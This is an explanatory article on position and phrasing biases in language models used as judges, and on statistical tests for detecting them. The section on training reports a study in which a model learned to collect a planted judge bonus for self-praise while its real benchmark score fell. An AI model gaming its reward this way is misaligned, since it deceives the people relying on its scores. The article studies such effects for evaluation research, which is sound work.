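# Position and phrasing biases in language models used as judges, and how to test for them

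## How a language model judges answers, and what counts as a bias

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using a large language model (LLM), called the judge, to assess text, usually text that another language model wrote. The judge returns a verdict, which can be a preferred answer, a tie, a label or a score. Researchers took up the practice because human raters are slow and expensive, and automatic metrics such as BLEU, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, are of little use when a question has many good answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic test. On MT-Bench, the paper's set of 80 multi-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

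A judge can agree with people four times in five and still, in the remaining cases, favour whichever answer comes first or sounds most confident. One study found that judges often reversed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. A flip is a change of verdict on the same item after a change that should not matter. Some flips are random and others follow a pattern, and anyone who relies on a judge needs to know which kind it makes.

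### What the judge receives and returns

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judging process as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the material to assess, C is the context around it (mostly the instruction), and ⊕ joins the two into one prompt. The verdict E comes from the model's probability distribution P, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. The model also receives an answer's content, tone and position together, in a single run of text.

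The usual formats differ in how many answers the prompt holds: one, two or a longer list, in the classification that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use in their survey *From Generation to Judgment*. Here is an invented prompt for the two-answer format, also known as pairwise comparison:

> Read the question and the two answers. Decide which answer is more accurate and more useful to the person asking. Give your reason in one sentence, then write A, B or TIE on the last line.
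>
> Question: Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?
>
> Answer A: Cold speeds up the recrystallisation of starch, which makes the crumb firm.
>
> Answer B: The fridge dries the bread out, so it hardens.

A judge might write one sentence saying that Answer A names the right process while Answer B repeats a common mistake. It then gives the letter A, which the evaluation software reads. Some prompts don't allow ties, while others split the tie option into "both good" and "both bad".

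To score a single answer, the evaluator drops Answer B and asks for a number, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. To rank a list, the evaluator supplies several answers and asks for an order such as C, A, E, B, D. Any of these prompts can include a reference solution.

Evaluators have a reason to prefer scores because they cost less than comparing every pair of answers. Ten models make 45 pairs for every question, and fifty models make 1,225. But Zheng and colleagues warn that scores can miss small differences between two answers, and may shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

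### Benchmarks, training and safety tests

Benchmarks are the most visible use. A judge compares or scores the answers of many models, and the totals become a ranking.

Suppose two equally good models are compared 1,000 times, so a perfect judge would give each 500 wins. A judge that reverses 10% of its verdicts at random would still give each about 500. If one model should have won 600, the random reversals would lower its total to about 580, but it would still rank first. Now suppose the models are equally good, but only one uses headings, and the judge favors headings. If the judge gives that model 10% of the comparisons it should have lost, it wins 550 to 450 and looks better than its rival. Running more comparisons would measure its 55% win rate more precisely but would not bring it closer to the correct 50%.

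In training the damage can go further, because the model under training adapts to the judge. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and the reward can be a judge's score against a list of criteria, or rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls this a standard way to train on tasks without checkable answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts:

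score = true quality + bias + noise

They then planted a bias by having a second judge add a bonus to the reward whenever it found one chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight such set-ups, the model in training, Qwen3-4B, learned to collect the bonus, as its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, down from 42.8 before training. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. Because the planted bias was explicit and the bonus fixed, these figures show that training can exploit a bias, but not how strong the biases of ordinary judges are. *Judging the Judges* (2026) points out that using a panel of judges reduces the effect of each judge's individual biases, but the trained model still inherits any biases the judges share.

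Safety evaluation often relies on an attack success rate, the fraction of attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model that the judge counts as successful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found them, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip. It warns that an attack may look stronger merely because it produces text that the judge wrongly counts as harmful. Results can also depend heavily on the choice of judge. When *MUSE* (2026), which presents a safety-testing platform, gave the same 190 conversation turns to two judges, GPT-4o labelled 12.1% as full compliance with a harmful request and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%.

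### Three places where a surface change can enter

In the bread example, an experimenter can swap the two answers so that the starch explanation comes second. The experimenter can also keep the order and phrase Answer A more tentatively: "I may be wrong, but I think cold speeds up the recrystallisation of starch." A third option is to leave both answers as they are and reword the instruction from "more accurate and more useful to the person asking" to "better for the asker, in accuracy and usefulness".

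Position bias is a systematic effect of an answer's position on the model's judgment. Phrasing bias is a systematic effect of the wording of the answers or the instruction when the content is unchanged.

These three routes need different remedies because the evaluator controls only two of them. The evaluator sets the order of the answers and can randomise it, so that no model benefits from always going first. The evaluator also writes the instruction and can at least give every model the same one. The wording of the answers comes from the models under test. If one of them habitually writes in a confident tone and the judge scores confident answers higher, that model has an advantage in every comparison, even when the order is randomised.

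Bias also depends on whether the judge compares two answers or scores each separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of MT-Bench answers and rewrote the losing one to be more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. Across four open-weight judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons and in 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately. Some of those flips may reflect real improvements, because a language model did the rewriting and open-ended answers allow no automatic check that only the style changed. A companion test was easier to check because both answers satisfied every formatting instruction, which software could verify, and the judge only had to assess compliance with those instructions. The judges gave the two answers identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, yet declared a tie in only 2% to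 7% of pairwise comparisons. Separate scoring looks safer on this evidence, though it may be steadier partly because it misses small differences between answers, as Zheng and colleagues warned.

### Bias, noise and error

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called sampling temperature sharpens or flattens that distribution. If a judge returns only a letter and, at temperature 1, gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3, two identical requests will get different answers 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "A" rises to about 0.84 and the disagreement falls to 26%. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token, which in principle eliminates the disagreement, though a little remains in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes,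 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

Random changes in a judge's verdict are noise, which has no preferred direction. If the verdict flips after the answers are swapped, that is weak evidence of bias until we know how often it changes without a swap.

A judge can give nearly the same verdicts every time and still be biased, because a bias shifts verdicts in a consistent direction. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, showing every pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would give the first position half of the wins. Qwen 3 8B's share differed from half by 0.192, although its agreement with itself over repeated runs was 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share differed by 0.125, with a self-agreement of 0.988. All the runs used temperature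 0, which raises repeatability. Lowering the temperature makes a biased judge look more dependable without changing its bias.

A third problem is error, the gap between the verdict and the right answer. A judge that calls every pair a tie has no position bias, phrasing bias or noise, but it is useless because it never identifies the better answer. Real judges have a milder form of this problem. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only surface features such as register or format, while others, as human annotators confirmed, made the claim go beyond its evidence. When the seven judges were set to a comparable level of steadiness, their verdicts correctly stayed the same for 94.5% of the surface edits, but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Judges also make errors when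 they don't know the right answer. In the 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths question in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

A judge's errors can also fall mostly in one direction, which an overall error rate doesn't show. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. The model was wrong on 4.72% of points overall. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its mistakes favored the answer. An evaluator who uses such a judge to decide which answers pass will pass too many.

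### Bias depends on the question put to the judge

Position is the easy case. The evaluator chose the order, so it carries no information about quality, and no sensible criterion makes it relevant.

Wording is a harder case because tone and clarity are sometimes part of what makes an answer good. For example, a curt reply to a grieving customer is worse for being curt. Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, a change of register should not change the verdict when the judge is assessing whether a claim fits its evidence, but should change it when the judge is assessing tone. They also don't treat hedging as only a matter of style, because removing "may" from a scientific claim makes the claim stronger. Tripathi and colleagues likewise define a distracting feature as one that is irrelevant to the criterion in the instruction.

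A vague instruction therefore makes phrasing bias hard to prove. The criteria in the default MT-Bench prompt include helpfulness, depth and creativity, so someone could defend a judge's preference for warm or confident prose as a judgment about helpfulness. That defense would not work if the instruction were to assess only the formatting. A different verdict may also be correct if rewording the instruction changes its meaning.

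A judge can also answer its question correctly when the question is the wrong one. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of cooperating models that was meant to count false assertions. Its judge counted any incompatible statement, including a model's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the problem under the same scoring. The mismatch was larger in some experimental conditions than in others, so it biased comparisons between conditions rather than just adding noise.

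### The statistical vocabulary

The two MUSE judges are an example. GPT-4o labeled 23 of the 190 turns as full compliance, and the other judge labeled 9. In all 14 disagreements over that label, GPT-4o was the judge that applied it.

The null hypothesis is the default explanation that an experimenter hopes to rule out. In this case, it is that both judges are equally likely to apply the label, so each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. Under this hypothesis, fourteen disagreements would all go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)^14, or about 0.00012. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It also does not measure the size of the effect or show which judge was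 right.

These data are paired because both judges labelled the same turns. Treating 23 of 190 and 9 of 190 as results from separate samples gives a p-value of roughly 0.01, which is much weaker evidence than a paired test gives. Pairing helps because some items are clear-cut and others borderline, and comparing each item with itself removes that variation. Experiments on bias can nearly always use pairing, by giving the judge the same item before and after the change.

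A 95% confidence interval is a range for the size of an effect, calculated so that if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the judge that accepted 10.4% of missing points, Zhu reports an interval from 5.5% to 15.5%. It is wide because the usable answers came from only 13 questions, and answers to the same question share a checklist and tend to involve the same mistakes. Zhu therefore treated each question, rather than each answer, as the independent unit. The MUSE result may have a similar problem. If several of the 14 disagreements came from the same conversation, they were not independent, and the p-value of 0.00012 is too small.

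## Testing for position bias by swapping the answers

To test a judge for position bias, an evaluator gives it each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. A judge that relied only on content, and always gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated, would pick the same answer both times.

### Four possible outcomes

Call the answers X and Y. The evaluator fixes these names before any judging, for example by letting X be the answer of one particular model throughout, or by tossing a coin for each pair. The procedure is then:

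1. Send the prompt with X in first place and Y in second, and store the verdict.
2. Send the same prompt with Y first and X second, in a fresh request, so that the earlier verdict is not in the judge's input.
3. Translate both verdicts from letters into answers. In the first request "A" stood for X, and in the second it stood for Y.
4. Put the pair in one of four cells: X won both times, Y won both times, first place won both times, or second place won both times.

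Verdicts are easy to misread after a swap, because a judge that replies "A" both times has reversed its preference. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) defines J(Q, X, Y) as +1 if the judge prefers the answer shown first and −1 if it prefers the one shown second. The judge is consistent on the pair when J(Q, X, Y) = −J(Q, Y, X).

Here is a constructed example with 200 pairs and no ties allowed.

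| | Y first: X wins | Y first: Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| **X first: X wins** | 90 (X both times) | 36 (first place both times) |
| **X first: Y wins** | 12 (second place both times) | 62 (Y both times) |

Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders, here (90 + 62) / 200 = 76%. In the other 48 pairs, the winner changed when the answers were swapped. The judge picked whichever answer came first in 36 of these pairs (75%) and whichever came second in 12 (25%), so it leans towards the first position.

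That ratio describes only the flips. The size of the lean across the whole set is the difference between the two kinds of flip as a share of all pairs, which is (36 − 12) / 200 = 12 percentage points. The table's margins show the same difference, since X won 126 of 200 comparisons (63%) when it came first and 102 (51%) when it came second. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 19 points.

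In *Judging the Judges*, a study of position bias in fifteen judges, Lin Shi and colleagues report the lean as a score called preference fairness. They multiply the number of flips to second place by the share of flips that went there, and subtract the same product for first place. In the example this is 12 × 0.25 − 36 × 0.75 = −24. With two answers, the result always equals the number of flips to second place minus the number to first, here 12 − 36. They then rescale it so that 1 means every pair flipped to second place and −1 means every pair flipped to first. The example scores −0.12, which is the 12-point lean with its sign reversed.

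Two judges can be equally consistent when the answers are swapped but differ in how strongly they favor one position. On MT-Bench, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had a position consistency of 0.70, but their preference fairness scores were 0.22 and 0.06, respectively. If we treat these averages as results from a single set of 100 pairs, each judge's verdict flipped on about 30 of them. Claude 3 Opus favored the second position in 26 of those pairs and the first in 4, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the second in 18 and the first in 12.

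Unusable verdicts should be counted separately. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest position consistency of any judge on DevBench, a software development benchmark, at 0.92. But it failed to return a valid verdict 96% of the time, so that score is based only on the few valid verdicts.

Swapping the answers usually can't distinguish a bias towards first place from a bias towards the label A, because most prompts label the first answer A both before and after the swap. Separating the two takes two more requests per pair, in which the answer labelled B comes first. The distinction makes no practical difference to an evaluator who always prints A before B.

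### The paired sign test

Verdicts can also flip by chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) re-ran identical prompts and found flip rates of roughly 3% to 8% for two judges. But if position has no effect, a judge whose verdict flips after a swap is as likely to have picked the answer shown first both times as the one shown second.

This gives the null hypothesis for the paired sign test, which treats each flip as a coin toss. With 48 tosses, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 36 to 12, in either direction, is

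p = 2 × P(36 or more heads in 48 tosses) ≈ 0.0007.

The p-value depends only on the 48 flips, not on the 152 consistent pairs. With 1,520 consistent pairs and the same 48 flips, it would still be 0.0007, but the net lean would fall from 12 points to about 1.5. A report should therefore give the net lean alongside the p-value.

Many papers call this McNemar's test, after a statistic for paired yes-or-no outcomes. The outcome here is "X wins", observed once with X first and once with X second. If b and c are the two counts of flips, the statistic is

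(b − c)² / (b + c) = (36 − 12)² / 48 = 12.0.

When the null hypothesis holds and there are many flips, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and 12.0 corresponds to p ≈ 0.0005. To allow for counts being whole numbers, some software subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 23² / 48 = 11.0 and p ≈ 0.0009. The sign test is the exact form of the same test, so there is little reason to use anything else, especially with fewer than about 25 flips.

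### Why not pool all the verdicts?

The 200 pairs produced 400 verdicts, and it is tempting to count how many of them went to first place. Each consistent pair adds one first-place win, each pair in the "first place both times" cell adds two, and the remaining 12 pairs add none:

152 + 2 × 36 + 0 = 224.

An ordinary binomial test of 224 out of 400 against one half gives p ≈ 0.02, which is weaker evidence than the paired test gives on the same data.

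The binomial test overestimates random variation because of the consistent pairs. When the same answer wins in both orders, it wins once from first place and once from second, so the pair always adds one first-place win. The 152 consistent pairs therefore add exactly 152 first-place wins, with no variation, but the test treats their 304 verdicts as independent coin tosses.

Both tests start from the same excess of 224 − 200 = 24 wins. The pooled test divides this by the standard deviation (the typical size of a chance departure) of 400 coin tosses, which is √400 / 2 = 10, and gets 2.4. But only the 48 flipped pairs can change the total, and each changes it by one win up or down. The right standard deviation is therefore √48 ≈ 6.9, which gives 24 / 6.9 ≈ 3.5.

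So the pooled test is too cautious when fewer than half the pairs flip and not cautious enough when more than half do. Suppose 150 of the 200 pairs flip, 88 in favor of the first position and 62 in favor of the second. The pooled test gives p ≈ 0.01, while the paired test gives p ≈ 0.04. Some judges are this inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that Llama3-8B-Instruct was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs.

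The binomial test would be correct if the evaluator instead showed 400 different pairs once each, in random order, because the verdicts would then be independent. That design uses the same number of requests, but it cannot identify which pairs get a different verdict when the answers are swapped.

### A package that changed its test

*pairwiseLLM* (Mercer, 2025), a package for the statistical language R, has language models compare pieces of student writing and then checks the verdicts for position bias. `make_pairs()` lists every pair, and `sample_reverse_pairs()` swaps the order within a chosen proportion of them, or within all of them if the user sets the proportion to 1. After the model has judged both sets, `compute_reverse_consistency()` matches the verdicts and calculates position consistency, and `check_positional_bias()` checks whether the verdicts favor one position.

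The older help page for that last function, *check positional bias*, describes the pooled binomial test. The function already counted the flips to each place, but its overall p-value did not use those counts. In the accompanying guide, pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, Mercer called a prompt template a strong candidate for production if its consistency was at least about 0.90, its first-place share was close to one half and the pooled test was not significant.

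Mercer (2026) published version 1.3.1 in September. Its manual describes a paired exact test on the two kinds of flip. The revised guide, also called *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, keeps the old p-values from a 2025 experiment but labels them historical, because the pooled test that produced them ignored the pairing. The archive holds only summary figures, but simple arithmetic recovers the flip counts from them if every pair received a usable verdict in both orders.

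The experiment used 20 writing samples, which make 190 pairs. With the fourth template and no extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a consistency of 0.937, a first-place share of 0.468 and a pooled p-value of 0.238, which met all three of the old criteria. A consistency of 0.937 means 178 consistent pairs and 12 flips. A share of 0.468 means 178 first-place wins among 380 verdicts, and the consistent pairs account for all of them because each contributes exactly one. In all 12 flips, the model therefore chose the answer in second place both times. The paired test gives p = 2 × (1/2)^12 ≈ 0.0005.

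Haiku was not unusual among the 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting that the guide lists for this template. The pooled p-value is below 0.05 in five of them, while the paired p-value, by the same arithmetic, is below 0.05 in twelve. The direction of the bias also varies, and all 16 of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's flips favored the first position. These biases appeared even though the template tells the judge to decide on content and not on position.

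These p-values call for caution for two reasons. First, some of the leans are small. Haiku's 12 flips amount to 6 percentage points, compared with 23 for Qwen3-235B, whose 44 flips all favored second place. Second, each writing sample appears in 19 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the p-values may be too small. Mercer's manual for pairwiseLLM gives a similar warning about its confidence interval for consistency, which comes from resampling the pairs as if they were independent.

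The manual also covers cases that evaluators writing their own scripts would have to decide how to handle. If there are no flips, the function returns no p-value because there is nothing to test. If a user has judged a pair several times in the same order, the package uses the majority verdict, or excludes the pair if the verdicts are tied. It does not separate models or templates, so a user who enters several at once gets a majority vote across all of them. According to the manual, a large p-value is not evidence that the judge has no position preference.

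### What to do with ties

If the judge may answer "tie", the table has nine cells instead of four, and the result can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats them. Here is a second constructed example, again with 200 pairs.

| | Y first: X wins | Y first: tie | Y first: Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X first: X wins** | 78 | 14 | 12 |
| **X first: tie** | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| **X first: Y wins** | 8 | 6 | 50 |

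The simplest way to handle ties is to drop every pair that has one. That leaves 148 pairs with 20 flips, 12 toward first place and 8 toward second, and the sign test gives p ≈ 0.50. The dropped pairs include 38 half-flips, in which an answer won in one order and tied in the other. The winning answer was in first place in 27 of these and in second place in 11. Dropping ties can discard most of the evidence of position bias, because when two answers are close, a weak preference for first place may produce a win in one order and a tie in the other.

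Something similar can happen in real data. *BayesJudge* (2026) sorted DeepSeek-V4-Flash's order-sensitive verdicts on SummEval, a set of news summaries, leaving out ties. It found 38 flips to first place and 68 to second, while another 36 cases, a quarter of the total, fitted neither pattern. A sign test comparing only the first two groups gives p ≈ 0.005.

Keeping ties as a third outcome lets the evaluator include the half-flips again. The evaluator counts the pairs in which an answer did better when shown first and those in which it did better when shown second. In the example, these counts are 12 + 14 + 13 = 39 and 8 + 5 + 6 = 19, and the sign test gives p ≈ 0.01. This method shows the direction of the bias but exaggerates its size, because it counts a change from win to tie the same as a change from win to loss.

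A score can preserve the size. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a comparison of judges with human votes, counts a tie as half a win for each side. By that rule X scores 60% when it comes first and 54% when it comes second, a net lean of 6 points. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) works with five verdicts, from +2 ("A much better") through 0 for a tie to −2 ("B much better"). If v₁ and v₂ are the verdicts in the two orders, the paper splits them into

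preference for the answer: q = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

preference for the place: b = (v₁ + v₂) / 2.

A judge that says "A slightly better" both times scores +1 each time, so b = 1 and q = 0, meaning that its verdicts reflect only the positions of the answers. The method assumes that the steps between verdicts are equally large, and it can go wrong near the ends of the scale, where a judge cannot express a stronger preference.

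The Stuart-Maxwell test makes no assumption about the distance between a win and a tie. It extends McNemar's test to more than two outcomes by comparing the table's margins. With X first, the totals for X, tie and Y are 104, 32 and 64. With Y first they are 91, 34 and 75. The differences are d₁ = 13, d₂ = −2 and d₃ = −11. If m₁₂ is the average of the two cells in which X won in one order and tied in the other, and m₁₃ and m₂₃ are the matching averages for X and Y and for tie and Y, the statistic is

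(m₂₃d₁² + m₁₃d₂² + m₁₂d₃²) / [2(m₁₂m₂₃ + m₁₂m₁₃ + m₁₃m₂₃)] ≈ 5.0.

With two degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.08. The test is less sensitive here because it ignores that a tie lies between the two wins. A significant result would not establish position bias without a check of the margins, because the test would also respond if the judge merely declared more ties when one particular model came first.

The same table has now given p-values of 0.50, 0.08 and 0.01, depending on the treatment. An evaluator who picks the treatment after seeing the data can therefore pick the conclusion, so the treatment has to be chosen beforehand. The count of 39 against 19 seems the best default for detecting a lean, since it uses every pair that changed and keeps the logic of the sign test.

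Evaluators commonly ask the judge about each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts disagree, so some recorded ties are not the judge's own verdicts. When Sadman Kabir Soumik applied this rule to 400 pairs from MT-Bench, in a separate paper also called *Judging the Judges*, the ties from Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 12 to 54. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges with a benchmark's reference answers and found that they were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs where swapping the answers changed the verdict, compared with 60% to 69% of the rest. A verdict that depends on the order therefore seems to contain almost no information about quality, which is a reason to record a tie.

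But the rule also hides which position the judge favored. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) called each judge four times per pair of answers, using two prompts in both orders, and counted a 2–2 split as a tie. Qwen, one of the judges, produced 929 such ties at temperature 0. In 905 of them, it had chosen the answer shown first all four times. A table of final verdicts would have made it look as if Qwen often found the answers equally good.

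The rule can also reduce accuracy. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing, Soumik found that the rule lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels by 11.1 points, because a tie is always wrong on this benchmark. Averaging is a less drastic option when a judge returns probabilities. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) averages the probability of each answer over the two orders, so that each answer is judged once in each position.

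A popular shortcut, showing the judge two copies of the same answer to see whether it prefers one, is also less informative when the judge can declare a tie. Soumik's five judges hardly ever preferred one copy, and he concluded that position bias was negligible. But GPT-4o's ties on MT-Bench rose from 14 to 83 under the swap rule, so many of its verdicts on real pairs changed with the order, whether through bias or chance. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) provides clearer evidence, with judges that returned only ties for identical answers but still showed order effects when one answer displayed citations and the other did not. Because a tie is the obvious verdict on identical texts, position can matter more when the answers differ and the judge has to weigh them.

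### How many pairs are enough

Only flips show whether the judge favors one position, so an evaluator first calculates how many flips the test needs and then how many pairs will produce them. Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when the effect is real, and 80% is the usual target.

Suppose a share π of all flips truly goes to first place, and the experiment yields m flips. If there were no lean, the observed share would vary around ½ with a standard deviation of 0.5/√m, and the test would call it significant at the 5% level if it lay more than 1.96 standard deviations away. With the lean, the observed share varies around π with a standard deviation of √(π(1 − π)/m). For 80% of the results to clear the threshold, π must lie 0.84 of these standard deviations beyond it. Setting the distances equal and solving for m gives

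m = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(π(1 − π))) / (π − 0.5)]².

For a 75:25 lean, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.36 = 1.34. Dividing by 0.25 and squaring gives about 29 flips. For a 60:40 lean the numerator hardly changes, but the denominator falls to 0.1 and the answer is about 194. The number of pairs is m divided by the flip rate:

| True lean among flips | Flips needed | Pairs if 10% flip | Pairs if 24% flip |
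|---|---|---|---|
| 75:25 | 29 | 290 | 121 |
| 70:30 | 47 | 470 | 196 |
| 60:40 | 194 | 1,940 | 808 |

Each pair takes two requests, so the sample size in the last row requires 3,880 requests for a judge that rarely flips. Whether this is worth the money depends on how far apart the models are. If 10% of pairs flip and those flips split 60:40 between the two positions, the net lean is only 2 percentage points, which matters when two models are 1 point apart but hardly matters when they are 15 points apart.

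These numbers are a little optimistic. The formula uses a smooth approximation, while the exact test counts whole flips, and its power at 29 flips is about 71%. The number of flips will also vary. With 290 pairs and a 10% flip rate, an evaluator should expect between 19 and 39 flips. The evaluator can keep adding pairs until they reach the target number of flips. This does not distort the sign test as long as they look only at how many pairs have flipped, not at which way.

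The flip rate is often unknown at the start, so a pilot run of 50 or 100 pairs is useful. Shi and colleagues found that verdicts flip more often when the two answers are similar in quality, so an evaluator can save requests by testing on such pairs. Consistency on these pairs will be lower than on ordinary data, and the net lean may well be larger.

Soumik arrives at a similar estimate for a different question. He used McNemar's test to compare how often a judge was right before and after a change in method, and estimated that detecting a difference requires 40 to 50 discordant pairs (those the judge got right under only one method), or an improvement of 4 to 5 points with 400 pairs. The formula gives a consistent result. With 45 discordant pairs, the split must be about 70% to 30%, a difference of 18 pairs, which is 4.5% of 400. But the smallest detectable effect grows with the number of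 discordant pairs. One of his comparisons had 95, so the improvement there would have to be nearly 7 points.

### Lists of three or more answers

With three answers there are six possible orders, and with five there are 120. Shi and colleagues avoid this growth by rotating the list, so that every answer occupies every place exactly once. Three answers need three requests:

- X, Y, Z
- Y, Z, X
- Z, X, Y

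Comparing five answers takes five rotations, so that each answer appears once in every position. The judge picks the best answer in each rotation, and it is consistent if it picks the same one every time. This standard is stricter than the one for pairs because the judge has more chances to change its choice, so consistency figures for five answers and for pairs are not comparable.

Rotation puts each answer in every position equally often, but it doesn't balance which answer comes directly before which. In the three orders above, Y comes directly after X twice and never directly before it. If X is a poor answer that makes the next one look good, Y benefits in two of the three orders. Adding the same rotations of the reversed list corrects this imbalance but doubles the number of orders to judge.

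To measure which positions a judge favours in lists of more than two answers, Shi and colleagues weigh preferences for first place against preferences for any later place. This keeps the score in the same form as for pairs, but it cannot distinguish a judge that favours the last place from one that favours the middle. Zero is also a doubtful baseline, because a judge that picked at random from a list of three would choose a later place two times out of three.

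Cochran's Q is more informative. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an extension of McNemar's test to more than two conditions, and uses it to compare a model's accuracy across different orders of the examples in its prompt. To apply the test to rotated lists, the evaluator randomly chooses one answer from each list in advance and records whether that answer wins in each position.

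In a constructed example with 120 lists of three, the chosen answer wins 52 times from first place, 42 times from second and 38 times from third. It wins from all three places in 24 lists, from exactly two in 18, from exactly one in 24 and from none in 54. With k places, C for the number of wins from each place, R for the number of wins in each list and T for the total of 132 wins,

Q = (k − 1)(k ΣC² − T²) / (kT − ΣR²) = 2 × (17,736 − 17,424) / (396 − 312) ≈ 7.4.

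With two degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.02. The 78 lists in which the chosen answer always won or never won cancel out of the formula, just as consistent pairs drop out of the sign test, so the result depends only on the other 42.

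## Telling a bias from random changes of verdict

Verdicts also flip by chance, so an evaluator has to compare any flip rate with the repeat disagreement, the share of verdicts that change when the judge receives an identical prompt again. Otherwise, two very different judges can look alike. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapping the answers changed 14.8% of the verdicts of Qwen3.8-27B and 13.9% of those of Clef, a model built on Qwen that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. But when given the same prompts again, Qwen changed 8.9% of its verdicts and Clef changed practically none. Beyond chance, the swap therefore changed about 6 verdicts in 100 for Qwen and 14 for Clef.

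### Identical prompts, different verdicts

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. The questions covered ten kinds of task, from coding to ethics, and both answers to each were good, so many of the comparisons were close. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that question. Disagreement varied widely across questions, with medians of only 4% and 6%, but each judge had eight questions on which more than 20% of its verdicts went against the majority.

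The share of verdicts against the majority is smaller than the repeat disagreement, which is the probability that two runs give different verdicts. If a judge picks the same answer in 90% of runs, 10% of its verdicts go against the majority, but the repeat disagreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Yagubyan's combined average of 13.6% therefore corresponds to a repeat disagreement of between 14% and 24%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the questions.

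At temperature 0, with ten runs per question, the shares of verdicts against the majority fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Some of this disagreement may reflect position bias, because the order of the answers varied at random between runs. Even a deterministic judge that always chose the first answer would have split its verdicts about evenly between the two answers, and GPT-4.1-mini's share did reach 50% on one question.

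*Pinned and Still Unstable* avoids this problem by keeping the answers in a fixed order. Its main experiment used four judges at temperature 0, each fixed to one model version. The judges compared ten models' answers with those of a reference model on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). They also scored single answers on MT-Bench. Each judge repeated all its judgments ten times.

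The study's flip rate, or repeat disagreement, is the share of pairs of runs in which the verdicts differ. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if nine runs favor one answer and one favors the other, 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%, disagree. The MT-Bench column below gives the share of first-turn questions on which a different model came out ahead on score, averaged over all pairs of models.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
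|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the comparisons. In the remaining 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. The other judges had a similar rate of disagreement on the comparisons where their verdicts changed, so the judges differ mainly in how many comparisons they judge inconsistently. Some of Haiku's consistency may come from the cloud platform, because the experiment did not switch off caching, which can return a stored verdict instead of a new one. All of these disagreement rates may therefore be too low.

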